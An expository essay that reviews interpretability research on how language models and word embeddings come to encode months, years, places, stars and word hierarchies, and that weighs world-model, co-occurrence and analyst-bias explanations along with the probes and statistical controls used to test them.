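Artiga's more serious objection is a dilemma. On the two loosest readings, very simple mechanisms qualify as representational, since a bee's learned link might be just two connected detectors. The stricter readings exclude these mechanisms, but the conditions they add may be what makes a mechanism representational, rather than the structural match. A rat planning a route is a convincing case of representation because it deals with places it can't currently see. The example may therefore persuade people because of the offline planning and not because of the structural match, which the cricket also has.

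Defenders can answer that offline planning succeeds only when the match is good. A rat that rehearsed routes on a badly distorted map would choose bad routes, and the distortion would explain why. Artiga accepts that structural matches help explain success and that offline reasoning probably needs one. He doubts only that using a match is what makes something a representation. In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) propose that a mechanism can exploit several structural similarities at once and compare them. Comparing them lets the mechanism detect inconsistencies and sets conditions that its content must satisfy. On this proposal, the match also contributes to the possibility of error, which many philosophers regard as a mark of representation. Mamak and Miłkowski concede that representational similarity analysis can't fully characterise such a mechanism, so the colour study's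 match between BERT and human colour space would be only a starting point.

Artiga also doubts that the conditions in the table belong together. A body clock can keep time for days without daylight, so a detector can work offline, and Facchin has offered further examples. If the conditions so easily occur separately, a concept that combines them may not pick out a real scientific kind. A defender of the distinction can concede this and base it on sensitivity to relations alone. Detectors that work offline are then not counterexamples, unless some component also responds to the relations between their states. The defender would have to give up the idea that one natural kind covers everything from a bee to a rat. That concession doesn't affect whether a language model exploits its map of cities, because the tests for exploitation don't assume that such a kind exists.

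The same holds for the claim that maps and detectors differ only in degree. A network might work out some distances between cities from the positions of their activations and look up others as stored facts. It would then rely partly on its map, and an experimenter could estimate how much by distorting the positions and counting the answers that change.

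## The case that features mirror the statistics of text

A network that relies on the distances between its city activations could still have learned those distances from the statistics of text. Suppose writers mention Memphis with Nashville more often than with Chicago. A network that learned only which words appear near each other would then place the two Tennessee cities close together. On this view, features mirror the domain's structure because words for nearby times or places appear near similar words.

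The idea that neighboring words reveal a word's meaning goes back to the British linguist J. R. Firth in the 1950s. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, applied it to the locations of 50 large US cities, using samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers. One statistical method scored two cities as similar if their names occurred in similar paragraphs, and a second placed the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The correlations between the resulting positions and the true ones were modest, ranging from 0.29 to 0.61 for longitude and from 0.32 to 0.44 for latitude. When 28 students marked the cities on a blank sheet, their average positions correlated at 0.81 and 0.83.

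Newspapers often print the state after the city, which might have revealed the cities' locations. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion-word collection, counting only how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.32. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method can't tell north from south, since a map and its mirror image contain the same distances. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional Middle Earth.

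These studies did not control what the text said, but Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) did in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*. They generated artificial texts about invented maps of 20 cities, using statements such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". Some texts included every statement equally often, while others included statements about nearby cities more often. They tested four standard models of word meaning on three maps and two kinds of statement, which made 24 tests for each way of setting the frequencies. The models produced a significant match with the original map in 23 tests when frequency depended on distance, but in only two when all statements were equally frequent.

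The texts with equal frequencies still described the maps, but these models mostly failed to recover them. A fifth model, which stores each sentence separately and compares cities only when someone queries it, recovered the maps. Text therefore contains geographic information both in how often names appear together and in the meaning of the sentences. A language model could learn from either, so the success of simple counting doesn't show that language models only count.

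### From counts to coordinates

Karkada and colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical theory that predicts the shape of the features. They began with static word embeddings of the kind that word2vec, a 2013 system, produces. These models learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words i and j together within a short stretch of text, and let P_i and P_j be their separate probabilities. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. The theory works with the normalised difference:

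M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

This score is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. Words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts score (2 − 1)/1.5, or about 0.67.

The scores for all pairs of words form a square table, or matrix. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers usually changes the list's pattern, but for some lists it only multiplies every number by the same factor. These lists are the matrix's eigenvectors, and each one's factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the patterns that account for most of the table. Earlier work by Karkada had shown that training a model like word2vec approximately finds these eigenvectors. Each supplies one coordinate of word i's embedding, φ_i√λ, where φ_i is the eigenvector's entry for that word and λ is its eigenvalue.

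The central assumption is that, for words such as the months, M_ij depends only on how far apart i and j are, so January and February should score the same as November and December. Each row of the months' table is then the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. This is a circulant matrix, and sine and cosine waves are always eigenvectors of a symmetric circulant matrix. Multiplying a list by the matrix adds up shifted copies of the list, each with its own weight. Shifting a wave doesn't change its wavelength, and because equal shifts forwards and backwards have the same weight, the shifts cancel out and only the wave's height changes.

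The four seasons make a small enough table to check by hand. Suppose a season scores 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0), which is a cosine wave with a period of one year. The winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.9. The other rows give 0, −0.9 and 0. The result is 0.9 times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The full set is:

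| Eigenvector (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.3 |

The first eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when an analyst subtracts the average before looking for principal components. The next two become the main axes. Scaling each of these two to length 1 and multiplying by √0.9 puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67), which are the corners of a square in calendar order. The last eigenvector adds a weaker third axis, which raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount. This bends the square into a saddle, similar to the one the months form in real embeddings.

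This order could change if writers contrasted opposite seasons more often than they mentioned neighbouring ones together. The scores might then be 1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. The alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the two yearly waves 0.6 each, so the main axis would group winter with summer. The circle therefore depends on a fact about text that researchers can check without examining a network.

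### Years, maps and linear probes

Historical years don't wrap round, so their table isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia the scores for both months and years fall off roughly exponentially with distance, and they solved this case for an open line as well. The eigenvectors are still waves, although they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave sets early years against late ones, and the next sets the middle years against both ends. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. Each wave's amplitude is

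a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where k is its frequency and σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades with distance. Fast waves have small amplitudes, so the first two principal components show a smooth curve, and the ripples that other researchers had noticed appear only in further components.

The same waves explain why a linear probe can read a date or a latitude from a curved arrangement. The probe outputs a weighted sum of the waves, and that sum can approximate a straight line. In the idealised case the team analysed, one sine wave captures about 61% of the variation in position along a line, and the first five capture about 89%. With r components, the squared error falls roughly as 1/r for a line and as 1/√r for a map, so halving the error for a map takes four times as many components. Gurnee and Tegmark's successful linear probes therefore don't show that Llama 2 has a straight axis for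 latitude. The theory also implies that a probe should recover coordinates from static embeddings, and researchers have since measured how well it does.

To test the predictions, Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They estimated σ from the word counts and used it to predict the curves for months and years. The predicted shapes and relative sizes of the waves fit well. The absolute sizes usually didn't, because the simplest form of the theory ignores negative eigenvalues, and about half of those in the real table are negative. The curve of years also has kinks at the two world wars, which come from what people write about rather than from the spacing of the years. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that co-occurrence no longer depends only on the gap between years.

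Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the match for the months of the year. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the gap between two months explained 87% of the variation in their scores. They also compared predicted and actual positions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.96 for the first four components, compared with 0.35 after they shuffled the months' names.

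Karkada and colleagues also found the month circle and the open curve of years in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For US states, they built a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The main components of that model, the word embeddings and Gemma all vary slowly across the map. But Gemma's strongest component for states tracked whether the name is split into two word pieces, as "New York" is, and they left it out of the comparison. Gemma's activations were also similar for years such as 1735 and 1835, because it processes years digit by digit. A language model's features evidently mirror the format of its input as well as which words occur together.

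### Deleting the evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the months form a circle because neighbouring months appear together. They set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. They left the rest of the table alone and computed embeddings of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their embeddings came close to the erased scores.

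The information had survived in how often each month appears with other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". Each month therefore has its own pattern of associations across the vocabulary, and neighbouring months have similar patterns. With 25,000 numbers per word, the embeddings could reproduce the zeros, but with only 1,000 they keep just the strongest patterns in the table. Thousands of words contribute to those patterns, so changing 144 entries out of 625 million hardly affects them.

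Smaller tables support this explanation. When the team combined the twelve months with just ten highly seasonal words, still without any month-month scores, the months came out in a circle. When they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. The error roughly halved each time the number of seasonal words quadrupled. The team identified seasonal words by how strongly their embeddings followed the months in calendar order. These smaller tests therefore show that such words are enough to rebuild the circle, but they don't show that anyone could identify the words without knowing the calendar. The main experiment used the whole vocabulary, so it didn't require this selection.

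Karkada and colleagues then built a model in which every word i has a favourite time of year, t_i. At time t, the word's probability is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero, falls off towards the opposite season and averages zero over the year. "Ski" would have its t_i in winter. If each word responds to the season independently, averaging over the year gives every pair a score that depends only on the gap between t_i and t_j. The symmetry that the theory began by assuming now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves also grow with the number of seasonal words, so in a large vocabulary no change to a fixed number of pairs can disturb them much.

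The deletion experiment rules out the simplest version of the text-based position, on which the circle just records which months people mention together. The remaining version is harder to distinguish from the case for world models. The time of year is part of the process that produced the text, so Gurnee and Tegmark could say that the embeddings have recovered a hidden cause from its effects. A defender of the text-based position can answer that the algorithm only compresses a table of counts, and that the time of year belongs to the theorists' explanation of the table. The experiment can't settle this disagreement about what determines a feature's content, since both sides expect the circle to survive the deletion.

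Because a few strong patterns run through the whole vocabulary, word counts alone could also produce compact features that let a probe place items it was not trained on.

### Chords and stars

Months and years involve only one kind of symmetry, in which shifting every item by the same amount leaves the co-occurrence scores unchanged. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to any group of symmetries, meaning a set of rearrangements that can be combined and undone. They proved that when such a group leaves the scores unchanged, the embeddings consist of the group's irreducible representations. "Representation" is a purely mathematical term here. An irreducible representation is a set of patterns that the rearrangements mix only with one another and that can't be split into smaller such sets. For shifts of the months, these are the sine and cosine waves.

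For a new example, the team extracted 24,000 chords from 371 Bach chorales and counted how often the 24 major and minor triads appeared near one another. The resulting scores should stay roughly the same when every chord moves up by the same interval, or when a mirror operation exchanges major and minor. A table with this symmetry needs only 19 separate numbers instead of 300, yet it captured 82% of the variation in the real scores. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that figure. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor, each ordered by the circle of fifths, in which each chord is seven semitones above the last. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The same structure appeared in ChordBERT, a small network trained on sequences of chords, with a similarity of 0.91.

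The other example returns to large language models. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) prompted seven models, ranging from 32 to 235 billion weights, about 188 stars, constellations and other objects, typically with text such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear map from eight principal components to each object's position on the celestial sphere, then tested it on an object they had left out. In six of the models, the map explained up to 65–85% of the variation at the best layers, with typical errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

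The sphere was prominent only when the prompts asked about closeness in the night sky, and the researchers had kept the wordings that worked best. With prompts such as "the temperature of X is", it barely appeared in the main components. Several models could also state the coordinates far more accurately than the sphere would allow. The one model without a clear sphere, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, located over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly. Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore left open what the sphere does for the models and whether co-occurrence explains it.

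Storan and colleagues proposed that it does. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the components should be spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine and cosine waves. The three slowest harmonics place the objects on a sphere, and the next five vary twice as fast. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mostly the slowest harmonics, though one largely reflected the difference between stars and constellations. The next four were the faster harmonics. Five of the seven models showed the same order.

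This pattern can't by itself show that co-occurrence produced the sphere. For the language models, the team analysed a table of similarities between activations instead of the table of word counts. Any table whose entries depend only on angle has spherical harmonics as its eigenvectors, wherever the entries come from. A model that had learned positions from a star catalogue and gave nearby stars similar activations would show the same harmonics. The month circle in Gemma has the same problem, so connecting either shape to co-occurrence requires evidence about text.

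The evidence for the sky is suggestive but thin. The 17-million-word Wikipedia sample showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, probably because most of the names have more common uses. Storan and colleagues then searched 24 astronomy books and kept four star guides in which closer objects did appear together more often. Embeddings from these 131,000 words matched the true positions with an average similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for Mistral. Some match was likely because they had chosen the books by a closely related measure. In a simulation, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind brought the match up to Mistral's level. A large model may well have been trained on that much stargazing prose, but nobody has shown that its sphere came from that text.

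### From fixed vectors to context

All these proofs concern static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. A language model computes a new activation each time a word appears, and no proof yet covers that process. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learned pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, so the same geometry would be a natural starting point for these models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) brings the theory closer to language models by analysing next-word prediction, the task they are trained on. It also finds that concepts emerge as principal components of statistics in the training data, although its exact results depend on simplified models.

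Experiments with artificial data suggest that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, organise facts in this way. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise which points in a large diagram are directly connected. The networks learned vectors for the points that reflected the layout of the whole diagram, including how far apart points were that had never appeared together. They could have memorised the same connections by giving each point an arbitrary vector and storing the connections in a lookup table. In a much simpler network, the team traced the layout to a tendency to favour the top eigenvectors, as in the theory of word embeddings. They leave the cause in transformers open, but argue that the usual explanations fail, because the layout appeared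 even when nothing in the training task rewarded it and a lookup table would have been just as compact.

The word "May" shows most clearly what the theory leaves out. Because "may" is also a verb, its static embedding lies off the month circle, and Karkada and colleagues had to exclude it when computing the axes. Storan and colleagues instead kept only the 16% of its occurrences that stood next to a number or another month, which raised the overall match from 0.90 to 0.96. When Gemma receives "May" on its own, the month stays out of place through every layer. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer and the circle becomes rounder. Word counts would lead us to expect the distortion, but its correction depends on the rest of the sentence, which a table with one entry per pair of words can't take into account. Karkada and colleagues have no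 theory of this correction. A defender of the text-based position could still say that the network is switching to the statistics of "May" as a month, but to do that it would have to work out which sense is meant.

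## The case that the analyst supplies the structure

Many of the findings described so far depended on the researchers' choices. For example, Karkada and colleagues left "May" out of the axes of the month circle, and Storan and colleagues kept only four of the astronomy books they searched.

Analysts also choose the labels, the layer, the coordinates and the two or three axes to plot. Sceptics argue that each of these choices can put the domain's structure into the result. They think activation space can be plotted in so many ways that someone who knows what a calendar looks like will eventually find a plot that resembles one.

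### A circle from structureless vectors

Suppose a network stores the seasons as four vectors at right angles: winter (1, 0, 0, 0), spring (0, 1, 0, 0), summer (0, 0, 1, 0) and autumn (0, 0, 0, 1). Every pair is the same distance apart, so the distances don't reflect the calendar's order. An analyst can plot the vectors with (1, 0, −1, 0) as the horizontal axis and (0, 1, 0, −1) as the vertical one. Winter is then at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), which are the corners of a square in calendar order.

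Someone who believed that summer follows winter could instead use the axes (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). The seasons would again form a square, in the order winter, summer, spring, autumn. A linear probe trained on labels finds axes like these automatically. The same method works for twelve months, or for any number of items up to the number of dimensions.

An analyst who doesn't build the axes from labels can still find a pattern by searching. Take four cities with random activations and look at their order along one random direction. Of the 24 possible orders, two are useful: west to east and its reverse. The chance of getting one of them is therefore 1 in 12. For 100 independent random directions, the chance that at least one works is

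1 − (11/12)¹⁰⁰

or about 99.98%. A language model with dozens of layers and thousands of dimensions in each offers far more than 100 directions.

Longer lists are much harder to match by luck. Seven weekdays can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, while twelve months can be arranged in almost 20 million. A search through 1,000 random planes would find the weekdays in the right order about 94% of the time, but the months only about once in 20,000 searches. Engels and colleagues' groups weren't random planes, and the weekday circle appears in several models, so its order is unlikely to be luck. But if each circle is considered on its own, the months are much stronger evidence than the weekdays.

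### Dead salmon and untrained networks

Neuroscientists faced this problem in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The team ran a standard analysis but deliberately did not correct for the number of places it tested in the salmon's brain. The analysis found places whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

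*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration on a BERT network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's principal components correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. One test in 20 passes that threshold by luck, so 200 tests would produce about ten such results. The correlations disappear under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

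A probe trained on the same random network is harder to dismiss, because it did better than chance on sentences outside its training set. A likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence depends on whether it contains "awful" or "wonderful". The information is real, but it comes from the input rather than from anything the network learned. A stricter threshold can't remove this effect, but comparing the trained network with a random one can show how much of it training added.

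Sparse autoencoders need the same comparison, even though they use no labels. Researchers often judge the directions these autoencoders find by automated interpretability. A language model describes what each direction responds to, and a score measures how well the description predicts new responses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed that good scores do not prove that training the transformer produced the directions. A direction that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and a random network could have one.

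This result challenges the evidence from the circles of days and months less than it challenges claims that a direction must be important to a trained network because people can understand it. Nothing in a random network would put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, so the order of the words still needs an explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing every finding against an explicit null hypothesis, meaning a version of the network or data that lacks the claimed structure. The options include:

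- giving the whole network random weights
- giving only one block of layers random weights
- shuffling the labels
- rotating the activations at random
- using a partly trained copy of the network

The analyst repeats the whole analysis on B random versions of the network. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value, roughly the probability of doing so by luck, is 1/(B + 1), so twenty versions are enough to bring it below 0.05. When researchers applied such a test to probing, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects were substantially smaller.

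The right null depends on the claim being tested. A random rotation preserves every distance between activations, so a circle of months would still be there afterward whether or not it was genuine. Shuffling the month labels would be a better test of the circle's order. Rotation is more useful for testing a claim that one particular neuron tracks the months, which should fail after the rotation because that neuron is mixed with all the others.

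### Categories, simplices and right angles

The sceptics' main case concerns categories such as "animal" and "mammal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next word piece. The text so far yields a vector λ(x), and each word y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to

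exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where the dot product λ(x) · γ(y) multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results.

Park and colleagues defined the vector for "animal" as one that, when added to λ(x), makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two of them. Every animal word therefore has the same positive dot product with the vector. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero.

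They derived a prediction about hierarchies: the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". In symbols,

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

They also represented a category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each member. If the model can vary the members' probabilities freely, the polytope is a simplex. A simplex with three corners is a triangle, one with four is a tetrahedron, and those with more corners need more than three dimensions.

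The team tested these ideas on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Most tests used Google's first Gemma 2B model, and the nouns gave similar results in Llama 3 8B. The step from a parent category to its child was nearly at right angles to the parent, and in plots, animal words gathered at the corners of the expected shapes.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues then ran the same code on categories that should have no such structure. One set was five lists of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These lists also formed a simplex, and the plots showed the same right angles. Plots of emotion words showed them too, as did plots of animal words after the critics replaced Gemma's word vectors with random numbers.

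A simplex alone is no evidence that a category is natural. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron. In general, k points form a simplex if none lies in the flat space that the others define, which requires at least k − 1 dimensions. Gemma has 2,048 dimensions, so almost any set of up to 2,049 points forms a simplex.

Words gathered at the corners would be more informative, but the plots of animals show the same words that were used to compute the category vectors. With 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, some direction almost always gives all of them exactly the same dot product. A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly noted that mammal words help determine both the "animal" and "mammal" axes, so they would land in the upper right of the plot whatever words were on the list.

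### What whitening does to angles

The right angles take more explaining. The critics put them down to the high number of dimensions and to a step called whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring any angle:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] is the average word vector, and Cov(γ) is a table of how the numbers in the vectors vary together. Whitening moves the average to zero and rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

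Suppose the words spread ten times as far horizontally as vertically. Two words at (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11 degrees apart. Whitening divides the horizontal positions by ten, which moves the words to (1, 1) and (1, −1), 90 degrees apart.

Golechha and colleagues show that if a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could put every word at right angles to every other. The predicted relations would then hold for any hierarchy, even a made-up one. Gemma has about 256,000 word pieces and only 2,048 dimensions, so this can't happen exactly. But the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. That standard deviation falls from 0.71 in two dimensions to about 0.022 in 2,048, which corresponds to being within 1.3 degrees of a right angle.

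High dimensions alone don't explain the parent-child result. If the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were equally long and at right angles, the step from "animal" to "mammal" would be at 135 degrees to "animal". In a made-up hierarchy, the angle is 90 degrees because the parent's word list includes the child's.

A nonsense hierarchy could have a parent category containing "dog" and "sandwich" and a child category containing only "dog". Suppose the two words' vectors, a and b, have length 1 and are at right angles, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The parent is then (a + b)/2, the child is a, and the step from parent to child is (a − b)/2. The dot product of the parent and the step is (1 − 1)/4 = 0, so they are at right angles. Park and colleagues give a general version of this calculation in an appendix, so both sides accept that a nonsense hierarchy can produce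 the right angle.

### The controls in the published version

To separate meaning from word lists, the published version of Park and colleagues' study includes a control that gives each word another word's vector at random. This keeps the overall set of vectors and the words in each category the same, but removes any connection between a word's vector and its meaning.

| Measurement | Real word vectors | Shuffled word vectors |
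|---|---|---|
| Score of new words on their category's vector (prediction: 1) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling categories, such as mammal and bird | Substantial | Near 0 |
| Cosine between parent and step to child, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, using a separate 70% sample of words for each category | Near 0 | Around −0.2 |

The third row confirms the critics' point. With complete word lists, the right angle appears whether or not the vectors carry any meaning, so it can't be evidence that the model represents a hierarchy.

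In the last row, each category has its own random sample, so the parent's sample no longer contains all the child's words. For random vectors and a parent with twice as many words as its child, the calculation above then gives a cosine of about −0.24 instead of zero. The shuffled vectors roughly match this. The real vectors stay at a right angle, which answers the objection. This is expected if animal words share a common component that can be found in any large sample of them.

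The first two rows matter at least as much. The team computed each category's vector from 70% of its words, and the other 30% scored close to the predicted value. Sibling categories also had similar vectors, which would not happen if whitening and high dimensions had made all the vectors perpendicular. These results are good evidence that Gemma's word vectors reflect part of WordNet's hierarchy. They don't show where the likeness came from, since it could also arise because words for animals appear in similar sentences.

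Moving λ(x) along the step from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by an average of only −0.06. This result adds less than it seems to, because Park and colleagues calculated these changes as dot products between the category vectors and the word vectors, which don't depend on any particular text. The changes are therefore another measure of the same geometry, and they come from the same words that determined the category vectors.

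The critics' result for emotions is also weaker than it first appears. Words for joy clustered around zero on the axis for sadness, where Golechha and colleagues expected negative scores because the two are opposites. But under Park and colleagues' theory, every word outside a category must score zero, so words for joy should score the same as unrelated words. The critics can reasonably object that such an axis is a poor tool for steering a model away from sadness, but that objection is about how useful the definition is and doesn't show that the measurement went wrong.

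The result depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues measured ordinary angles without it, the right angles between parents and steps disappeared. They defend whitening on the grounds that the model's predictions stay the same under any reversible linear change to the word vectors, provided that λ(x) undergoes the matching change. But this means that the predictions by themselves can't establish whether ordinary or whitened angles are the correct ones. Park and colleagues choose the whitened angles by requiring that concepts which can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, be at right angles. Their method covers only the model's final layer, and they leave the geometry of the earlier layers open.

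### When a guided search is fair

It is reasonable to use labels to search for structure, since nobody could find latitude among thousands of dimensions without knowing the latitude of some places. The search becomes a fair test if the analyst then commits to a prediction that could fail. Suppose an analyst tries 100 random directions and finds one that puts four cities in the correct order by latitude. The analyst could then use that direction to predict the order of ten new cities. If it had matched the first four only by chance, the probability of it ordering all ten correctly would be about 1 in 3.6 million.

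Park and colleagues tested new words this way, and Gurnee and Tegmark did the same with places left out of their probe's training. Their probe nearly failed the test for New York. Karkada and colleagues went further and predicted the curves of months and years from word counts alone.

Success on new items rules out luck but not every rival explanation, since the probe on the random BERT network also worked on new sentences. A good prediction is therefore one that would fail if the rival explanation were true. An untrained network is a suitable comparison for the claim that training produced a structure, but the claim that a language model captures more than word counts do has to be tested against a simple model built from text.

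*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests that researchers register their analyses in advance, as many psychologists now do. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. By that standard, Engels and colleagues could pick out the month circle by eye, and later studies could test the finding by looking for the same twelve words in the same order in another model.

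The sceptics are right that the analyst decides what to ask, which kinds of answer to allow and how to measure error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this, but argues that once these choices are made, how well each answer fits is a fact about the network. Several answers may fit equally well, as studies of single networks have found. In the dispute over categories, Park and colleagues chose whitened angles and WordNet's lists, but they used both for the real and shuffled vectors alike, and only the real vectors predicted where new words would fall.

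## How much simple baselines already recover: places, dates, pain and emotion

Probes need a control like Park and colleagues' shuffled word vectors, because part of a probe's score may come from what the probe itself learns from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known version in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" gets the tag for adverbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

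A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the network could memorise most of the random tags, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo.

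Critics soon questioned whether random tags make a fair comparison. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked the least selective on a control task, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe.

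Control tasks work better when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved only this shortcut. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls.

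The main worry for a map of cities is that names and the words around them contain regularities that carry over to new places. To measure the effect of these regularities, researchers need a baseline that can use them too. Memorisation is less of a worry because each name appears only once in Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, and memorising a random location for Paris wouldn't help a probe place Lyon.

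### Places and dates from word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated two of Gurnee and Tegmark's analyses with static word embeddings in place of Llama 2's activations. He used their lists of world places and historical figures, their train-test split, and the same kind of linear probe. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText, without running the names through a network. The probes still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with about 0.9 and 0.8 for Llama 2.

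An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore added a stronger baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. It learns this vector from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it is linked with. The table covers only test items that have such a vector. In the full lists, 89% of places and 63% of figures have one.

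| Source of the vectors | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) | Year of death, R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
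| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places, and their R² on year of death is close enough to Llama 2's that the difference could be chance. But Pythia's median error for places is less than half that of the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can offset many good predictions. Pythia evidently locates a typical city much more accurately but makes more very large errors.

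The article vectors also have an unfair advantage. Each is already matched to the right place or person, which a language model has to identify from the name alone, and the articles come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the lists. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed word associations can reproduce most of the probe's score once someone supplies the right identity.

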